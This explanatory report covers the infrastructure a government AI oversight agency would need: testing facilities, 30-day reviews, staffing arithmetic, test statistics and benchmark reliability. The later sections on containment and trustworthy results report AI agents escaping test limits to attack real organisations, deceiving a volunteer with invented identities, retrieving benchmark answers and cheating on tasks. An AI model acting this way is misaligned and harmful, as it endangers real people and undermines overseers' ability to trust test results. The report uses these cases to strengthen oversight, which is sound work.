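# Infrastructure a new AI agency could build to oversee AI systems

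## What would an AI oversight body need to build, and what exists already?

To oversee AI, a government needs both a law and an agency able to carry it out. The agency must obtain the AI model it is judging, or at least a way to run it, and test it well enough to learn something the developer has not already disclosed. After the model is released, the agency must find out what goes wrong. These tasks are hard for an outsider because the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, hold the models, most of the test results and the records of use.

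Oversight infrastructure is the standing facilities, data systems and staff that a public body uses to check AI systems. It is distinct from rules, which state what a developer must do; standards, which set the methods and thresholds for judging whether the developer did it; and enforcement, which is the orders and fines that follow if it did not. A country can have some of these without the others. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that his administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did. The pact is a rule of sorts with no infrastructure behind it. Britain, by contrast, has a well-equipped testing institute that cannot compel anyone.

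The infrastructure has five components, and each answers a different question:

- Testing: what can a model do, what does it tend to do, and do its safeguards hold?
- Access: how do testers reach the model and the company's records lawfully, without creating a new way for either to leak?
- Registers: which models and developers exist, and who answers for each of them?
- Incident and use data: what happens once people are using the model?
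- Compute monitoring: who has the processing power ("compute") to train or run a frontier model, and what are they doing with it?

The components depend on one another. The agency can use a register to decide where to send its testers, and incident reports to find problems the testers missed. Data on compute might reveal a developer that never registered.

### The 2021 case for government measurement

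*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) makes an early, detailed case for building this sort of capacity. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, one of the companies such a body would monitor. They argued that governments had too little information about AI. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but for AI they relied on convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. As a result, facial recognition, deepfakes and biased language systems had each spread before officials had the means to examine them. Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could fix this by collecting and combining the benchmark scores, papers and figures on computing use that AI researchers already produce regularly.

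Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement, which means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which means doing so continually to show changes. Their example was facial recognition. Gender Shades, a 2018 academic project, found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results because companies keep updating their products, so a system that passes once may later fail.

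They proposed that governments check AI systems already in use for bias, robustness and potential for misuse, and track new capabilities through publication counts, benchmark progress and the inputs to research (data, money, talent and compute). They also suggested closer study of particular fields, such as medical diagnosis or software that attacks other software. If monitoring showed offensive security applications developing much faster than defensive ones, a government could shift its research funding in response.

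They advised starting small. Their pilot projects included:

- finding out whom existing AI datasets leave out, and paying to fill the gaps;
- using publication data to see where a country's research is strong or weak;
- running competitions to measure progress in, for example, industrial robots or flaws in widely used vision systems;
- tracking which economically important tasks AI systems have taken on, as an early sign of effects on jobs;
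- recording concrete cases of harm at national level;
- monitoring who controls the talent, data and compute that AI development needs.

Whittlestone and Clark favoured having government set the objectives and keep the core datasets, indexes and search tools, while universities and private contractors did some of the work. Keeping the core in-house would tie the results to policy decisions and train technically able officials. They most feared a measurement office with no connection to the parts of government that make decisions. They also predicted that if governments did nothing, private interests would fund measurement schemes that suited them.

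Some of this now exists. The most developed part is testing before release: government testers in Washington and London now examine models before the public can use them, sometimes with the safeguards removed. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 paper did not propose this. They said in a footnote that they were not asking for privileged access to company information, and that governments would study what an ordinary customer could buy. Testers now get earlier access because a customer sees a model only after release, which is too late if the worry is that release itself would be dangerous.

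Existing institutions match the other proposals only in part. The jobs pilot has a British counterpart in the AI Economics Institute, which gets an additional £23 million over three years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The US testing centre is now officially responsible for comparisons between countries, as shown in the task list published in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* (June 2025). That list concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and flaws in foreign systems. It omits bias in everyday products, which supplied many of the 2021 paper's examples. National recording of harm has advanced least in the United States, where New York has acted before the federal government. Its RAISE Act requires large developers to register by 1 January 2027 and from then on to report critical safety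 incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

### What stands in December 2026

The American body has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

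CAISI mainly tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's dangerous capabilities when it refuses their requests. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

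The figure of 40 comes from the centre itself, and outsiders have little way to judge how thorough each evaluation was. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The article adds that no one in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. By November the centre also had no permanent director, and its officials were reporting informally to the White House.

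The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no regulatory powers either, but it is much larger. It reports funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing power. It works by cooperation, measuring the capabilities of advanced AI alongside developers and recommending ways to reduce the risks, according to a minister's written answer of March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke about AI risk in late November, he still only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

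Policymakers do listen to UK AISI. Burnham based his warning on a letter from the institute, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes its judgement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Whittlestone and Clark thought a new office might lack this connection between measurement and decisions. Transformer reports that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because companies choose what goes into those documents and some of the American work may be classified.

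The EU AI Office is the exception because it has enforcement powers. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's duties on the developers of these models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) in total.

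The Office is still assembling the tools it needs to use these powers. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the Office has set up an outside consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and France's national testing laboratory. Capgemini will model the risks of AI-assisted cyberattack, build evaluation tools and carry out assessments on demand. The consortium must first work out how to test these models, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for them did not specify how. ITPro suggests that the work could lead to compulsory technical audits before models are released.

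| Body | Legal powers over developers | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | None; tests under voluntary agreements | Less than a third of UK AISI's, by Transformer's account | $10m a year from Congress; about $15m in 2026 with a federal loan |
| UK AISI | None; tests by cooperation | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | £66m a year (about $89m); a further £120m announced in October 2026 |
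| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Commission staff, with an outside consortium for cyber risk | Part of the Commission's budget |

Press accounts disagree about how much more the British institute spends than the American one. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six, while ABC News says the American budget is about one-eighth of the British. Most of the difference comes from what each counts as American spending. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the yearly $10 million. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the British budget of £66 million is about $89 million. That is 5.9 times the larger American figure and 8.9 times the smaller, so "one-eighth"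 slightly understates the gap. The extra £120 million will probably widen it, but HM Treasury did not say what period the money covers, so an annual ratio would be a guess.

New York's AI testing programme shows how a lack of access limits testers. Governor Kathy Hochul launched the programme, the first in the country to be run by a state, at Binghamton University in November 2026. It has more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. But it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget, and the RAISE Act will not give it access to unreleased models.

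### The executive order of June 2026

Federal policy on access is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave a group of departments 60 days to set up a two-part process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The first part is a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capability, and a threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials whether a model crosses that threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". The second part is a voluntary framework. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing would qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials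 to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The wording provides for less than the 30-day figure suggests. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days, or none, stays within the framework. The days are counted back from release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. The threshold covers only cyber capability, so a model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not meet it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note, says that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14.

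Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors and leave the final decision with the government. She accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources. Time could be the bigger problem, since the window is 30 days at most, though these centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

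The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, but it does not cancel powers that other laws provide. Transformer reports that the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a time, and delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. CAISI, which did not itself have the power to block models, seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline, and its findings appear to have had little influence on the decision.

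The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with voluntary help from industry, to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate the patches. This is useful standing infrastructure, but it covers flaws in ordinary software, so a company whose AI agent had misbehaved would have no particular reason to report the incident there.

### What "a new agency" can mean

People who call for a new AI agency may mean any of three things. The first is a statutory regulator, which a legislature creates and gives its own legal powers. The second is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. The third is an existing office made larger and more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives,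 would do this on a modest scale by writing CAISSI's duties into law and raising its funding to $20 million, still less than a quarter of UK AISI's. The plans differ over who should own and run the five components, but any of these bodies would need to build them, hire them or take over what CAISSI already has.

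## How would a government testing facility for AI models work?

A testing facility for AI models is a secure computing centre with specialist staff, built so that a model can attempt dangerous tasks without causing harm. The staff give the model many short tasks, run longer exercises with experts, try to break the model's safeguards and report what they find. UK AISI has published much of its software and several accounts of its tests, including some that went wrong, so a new agency could build on that work.

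### A 30-day review, step by step

Suppose a developer gives the agency a new model for the full 30 days that the June 2026 executive order allows. The steps in this example schedule overlap because they would take more than 30 days if done one after another.

| Step | Days | Equipment | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 1–2 | Secure file exchange; a record of the exact version | Case manager, lawyer, security officer |
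| Hosting or connection | 2–4 | A secure cluster that holds the model, or a logged link to the developer's servers | Infrastructure and security engineers |
| Elicitation | 4–9 | Tools for the model to use; a large processing allowance | Machine-learning engineers |
| Automated tests | 5–15 | Task library, isolated machines, log storage | Evaluation engineers, statistician |
| Expert-led tests | 8–24 | Simulated networks; classified rooms and computers | Cyber specialists, biologists, cleared staff from other agencies |
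| Safeguard tests | 12–25 | The release version, with its protections on | Specialists in breaking safeguards |
| Report | 25–30 | Classified and unclassified systems | Lead evaluator, policy staff |
| Retest | After changes | Saved, runnable copies of the earlier tests | Part of the original team |

When a model arrives, staff record its version, the limits the developer has set on its use and the results of the developer's own tests. They should ask for a version with reduced safeguards, to test what the model can do, and the version the developer means to release, to test how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach. The agency also has to choose which models to test. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best then available.

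A facility without legal powers can test only what developers hand over, and politics can interrupt that access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites press reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

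Engineers then get the model running. The simpler option is to leave it on the developer's servers and have testers send requests over a remote link. The agency needs its own software on that link to log each request and control spending. The agency can instead host a copy on its own processors. Some tests require this because testers need the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Hosting a copy requires much stronger security because thieves could steal the model from the agency as well as from the developer.

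Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability so that a test does not understate it. Engineers adjust the prompts and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and time limits. They also decide how many tokens the model may use in each attempt. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and counting them measures how much work a model does. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute caps its short cyber tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over the years, and that the cap understates what current models can do. The institute allows 100 million tokens on longer exercises, and scores were still rising at that limit.

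The automated tests can start while this work continues. UK AISI runs many of its evaluations on Inspect, software that it wrote and released free of charge in May 2024. The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, covers components for writing prompts, giving a model tools, holding long conversations with it and having another model grade the answers. A companion library holds more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In June 2026 AISI also published a guide to the equipment around Inspect, which it divides into five layers:

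- Evaluate: the framework that sets tasks, scores them and keeps the logs;
- Isolate: the sealed environments in which a model's code runs;
- Connect: the audited link to developers' models;
- Run: the machines, data and computing power that each researcher works with;
- Scale: supercomputer capacity for hosting the largest models whose weights are public.

An agency could adopt all or part of the set. Apollo Research, an independent testing group, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build.

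The tests become outdated faster than the software. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a UK AISI set of 95 short cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as analysing compiled programs and attacking websites. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks. In a related analysis, AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take a human expert eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. A test can't be used to compare the best models once they all solve every task. The agency therefore needs permanent staff to write harder tasks and paid experts to attempt them, so that it can measure how long they take a person.

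Expert-led tests cover what automatic scoring misses. In cyber, specialists give the model access to a simulated network and study what it does. Biology is harder to simulate because the last steps of making a pathogen take place in a laboratory. Biologists can question the model at length and grade its plans, or give it the part of the work that is done on a computer. AISI took the second approach in October 2026, when it tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects less than it seems to. A trial comparing novices with and without the model would measure more directly how much it helps in practice, but recruiting people and supervising them in a laboratory would be hard to fit into 30 days. The agency would probably have to run such trials separately.

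Some tests require classified material, which is the strongest reason for a government to do some of the testing itself. To find out whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, for example, the examiner needs classified questions and answers, computers cleared to hold them and people cleared to read them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal AI law, warns that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between US agencies do not yet exist in usable form. Thirty days is too short to negotiate them, so the agency would have to settle them before it received the first model.

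For the safeguard tests, specialists switch to the release version and try to make it do what its developer has forbidden. A pass mark would be of little use, because every model would fail. UK AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarises two years of testing. It is more useful to measure how long it took to get past the safeguards and whether the same method works for many kinds of forbidden request. Testers should send these findings to the developer immediately, since the 30 days may leave time for a fix.

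The final report should give the version tested, the token allowance, the number of attempts and successes, and what the testers did not try. Staff will probably need to write a classified edition for national security officials and another that the developer can read. If the developer then changes the model, some of the results will no longer apply. OpenAI's proposal, as Khan describes it, calls for clear thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. Setting those thresholds well requires knowing how much a small update can change a model, and UK AISI has one instructive case.

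### What ten runs of a cyber range can show

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model can try attacks without touching real systems. UK AISI built a range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company's network, because short tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires many steps across several machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

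Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish all 32 steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Anthropic then supplied a later checkpoint (a newer saved version of the same model), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial range that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

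Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed. A Wilson interval shows how rough. If a model succeeds in a fraction *p* of *n* attempts, the 95% interval for its underlying success rate runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

This gives a range of about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 31% to 83% for 6 in 10. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). So the scores on "The Last Ones" do not establish that the later checkpoint was better. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" makes that more likely and is enough to justify retesting, but a regulator that set its threshold at "succeeds half the time" could not tell whether either checkpoint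 met it.

A single run can also change the published result. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI's later post gives 3 of 10.

Ten runs are enough for some decisions, though. One success proves that the model can do the task, and an attacker can try more than once. Even if the first checkpoint's true success rate were only 11%, an attacker who made five independent attempts would have a better than 40% chance of succeeding at least once. But a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate as high as 28%, and it would take about 73 failures in a row to bring that upper limit down to 5%. An agency needs many more runs to declare a model safe on some measure than to raise a concern.

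The largest uncertainty is how closely the range resembles a real target, and extra runs would not reduce it. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alert. UK AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has gained access, but says it cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute is building ranges with active defences.

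### A secure facility for an enlarged CAISI

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes such a facility for the United States, called "CAISI+". Its core would be an air-gapped computing cluster, meaning one with no connection to outside networks. The cluster would meet Security Level 5, the standard the research organisation RAND describes for protecting model weights against the most capable foreign governments. Less sensitive tests would run on computers at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

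The cluster could be modest. The memo cites an estimate of 128 to 512 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models), while Meta used 16,000 to train one version of its Llama 3.1 model. Set-up would cost $155 million to $275 million, and running the centre with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. These figures date from mid-2025, when CAISI had $10 million a year. At an assumed $50,000 each, 512 processors would cost about $26 million, a small part of the set-up cost.

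The secure cluster is the expensive part of the plan and also the least certain. According to Gladstone AI, a consulting firm cited in the memo, no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough to stop a determined foreign government, so reaching Level 5 would take new research. Under the memo's timetable, construction would start 12 to 18 months into the programme, and in the meantime the centre would borrow classified computers from the national laboratories. The Federation accepts that without a secure cluster, holding model weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft, and that being unable to hold them would severely limit the centre's tests. A new agency should therefore expect to work mainly through remote links for its first year or two.

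In an emergency, the centre's director would also assess the threat and warn the President and the National Security Council directly. This work would need the same staff as scheduled reviews, so if reviews took up all their time, nobody would be free for a crisis.

### How many reviews can it carry?

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, within a fixed time. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that such a requirement constrains developers only as far as the agency has the capacity to carry it out. A heavy workload would weaken the rule because CAISI would be more likely to miss deadlines.

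An agency with enough review teams for its average workload could still often run short. If it does 40 reviews a year and each takes 30 days, an average of 40 × 30 ÷ 365, or about 3.3, will be under way at once. If models arrive at random through the year, four teams handling one review each would be too few about 24% of the time. Six teams would reduce that to about 5%. Real arrivals may be more bunched, because competitors sometimes launch close together. Retests would also add work. If every model comes back for ten more days after changes, the average rises to 4.4 reviews at once.

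If each team had 12 people, a plausible size, six teams would need 72 specialists. The Federation's proposed staff of 80 to 150 could just about cover this, though at the lower end few people would be left to write new tests. The present American centre has less than a third of UK AISI's staff and almost certainly could not staff six teams.

Khan is right, and may even understate the problem. An overloaded agency can finish a review on time and still fail, because it may have met the deadline by making five attempts instead of ten, cutting the token allowance or skipping a retest. An official reading the report might not notice the difference. A minimum standard for each review would help, because the agency would then have to declare any review that fell short of it incomplete.

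Khan suggests matching the agency's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension would protect the public better, but developers would have to wait when the agency was late, and a fixed deadline gives the agency a reason to finish. Extra capacity would also not resolve her other complaint, that under OpenAI's plan the agency could test a model perfectly, find it dangerous and still have no power to stop its release.

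She also thinks that, at the roughly $100 million a year a draft House bill implies, the facility would be limited mainly by expert staff and classified computing environments, not by money for computing, because running a finished model takes far less processing than training one. Evidence from Britain partly qualifies this. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that tests which bring out a model's true ability are becoming longer and more expensive, that some now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and that faster release cycles leave less time to run them.

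At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, ten attempts at 100 million tokens each would cost $10,000, and the 73 attempts needed for a convincing negative result would cost $73,000. That is less than a specialist's salary, but it covers only one exercise with one harness. A full review needs several exercises and several harnesses, plus comparison runs on older models. If CAISI did forty reviews a year, its 2026 budget of about $15 million would provide $375,000 for each, including staff. The Federation's budget would provide $1.7 million to $3.9 million for each. Computing costs would therefore strain the present centre but be manageable for the enlarged one, so Khan's point about staff depends on the centre's budget.

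Better statistics can save some of the money. UK AISI's free tool, optstop, ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks, which included mathematics problems and writing exercises, involve many cheap repetitions, so the savings would be much smaller on a cyber range with ten expensive attempts. Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare but important, as it often is in tests for dangerous abilities, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

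### Keeping the model inside the test

In the summer of 2026, several models attacked real systems while being tested. OpenAI disclosed in July that agents in one of its internal cyber evaluations had exploited weaknesses in their test environment. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unnamed model that OpenAI has since taken offline. According to OpenAI, as reported by The Indian Express, the agents retrieved benchmark answers from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

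Other cases began with mistakes in the set-up. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from the test environments of outside contractors and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. OpenAI described a similar failure at Irregular, a security firm that tests models. Testers there told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website, which OpenAI says the model took for part of the simulation.

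The British case is the most relevant to a public facility because it happened in one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cyber challenge. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

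Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions, but 21% is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would do this. Most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left messages and accounts in public view, which agents in later runs found and used, so the runs were not independent. UK AISI could not say how well the agents understood that their targets were real.

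None of the British agents broke out; UK AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the filters that normally block harmful requests. OpenAI says the instructions named the simulated networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. But nothing in the network enforced those limits, and nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring caught it on 28 July. Staff shut everything down within about an hour.

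UK AISI already had a framework for containing models during tests. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how to build a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model's commands run. The testing software, Inspect, stays outside the sandbox and passes in only the commands that the model requests. Testers then limit which tools the model can use, how firmly the sandbox is separated from the host computer, and what the model can reach over a network. In July, the separation from the host held. The fault was in the network limit, which UK AISI had deliberately relaxed after judging the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models.

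To prevent a repeat, a shared facility would need several things in place before a review starts:

- A network that is closed unless someone justifies each opening. Copies of common software tools inside the range would remove much of the need for the internet.
- Monitoring that follows each run live and can stop it, with someone on duty who has the authority to do so.
- A check that the barriers work as configured. Engineers should try to reach the outside from within the range, since both the testers and the model may wrongly believe that it is sealed.
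- A check that the task has a legitimate solution, and clear instructions about what is off limits. Instructions help, but the barriers must hold if the model ignores them.
- Separate machines and accounts for every run, so that one agent cannot leave help for the next.

Closing the network makes a test less realistic and could lead testers to underestimate a model, but this drawback may be tolerable. In September, AISI measured unsanctioned attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entirely in simulation and found that it made them more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Using a simulation allowed the testers to study the behaviour that had alarmed them in July without exposing anyone to it.

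A containment failure also reduces testing capacity. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, after tightening network controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). At the illustrative rate of 40 reviews a year, a nine-week stop would disrupt about seven reviews. If the rules let developers proceed once the review deadline passes, those seven models could reach the public without a complete review.

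A facility that serves several developers must also keep their models and data apart. Engineers at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own research platform. For less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step chain that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. At that price, an agency could repeat the exercise before every review, using the strongest model it has.

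## When can the facility's test results be trusted?

A competent facility with honest staff can still report a wrong result. The harness may limit what the model can do, the scoring rule may mark its work incorrectly, the tasks may contain errors, or the test may have become too easy. The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers measured all of these problems in 2025 and 2026, mostly on public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Some of the errors were as large as the uncertainty from making only ten attempts, and more attempts would not have reduced them.

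### The harness and the scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, published on the same day: 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The harness mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its effort set to "none". The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run.

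OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew long. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

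Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness compares companies on equal terms, and the adapter shows what a customer can get from the product. But comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% with the adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness with Sol's 7.8%.

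Any legal threshold therefore has to specify the harness. Astra would have exceeded a limit of 80% on this benchmark in one harness but not in the other. For dangerous abilities, the higher score should count, because a skilled attacker will also look for the best set-up. The agency can't rely on the developer to find that set-up. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 because it was puzzled by a low score on a well-known benchmark, but a developer has much less reason to question a low score on a test of whether its model can help with biological weapons.

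The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR, a non-profit testing group, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

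| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

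An agency should choose its rule before it sees the scores, because the choice could determine whether a model crosses a threshold. It should then close each loophole and rerun the task, which a 30-day review may not leave time for.

### Faulty tasks and saturated tests

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 500 programming problems that the industry had used to compare models. Each problem gives the model a bug report from a real software project, and hidden tests check its repair. Three experts had reviewed each problem in 2024 to remove bad ones. In the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct repair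 that used another name failed.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, were faulty. A model that had never seen the answers would have struggled to score much above 84%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. But the models had seen some of the answers. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original repair or the exact problem text for certain tasks. Faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, so the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

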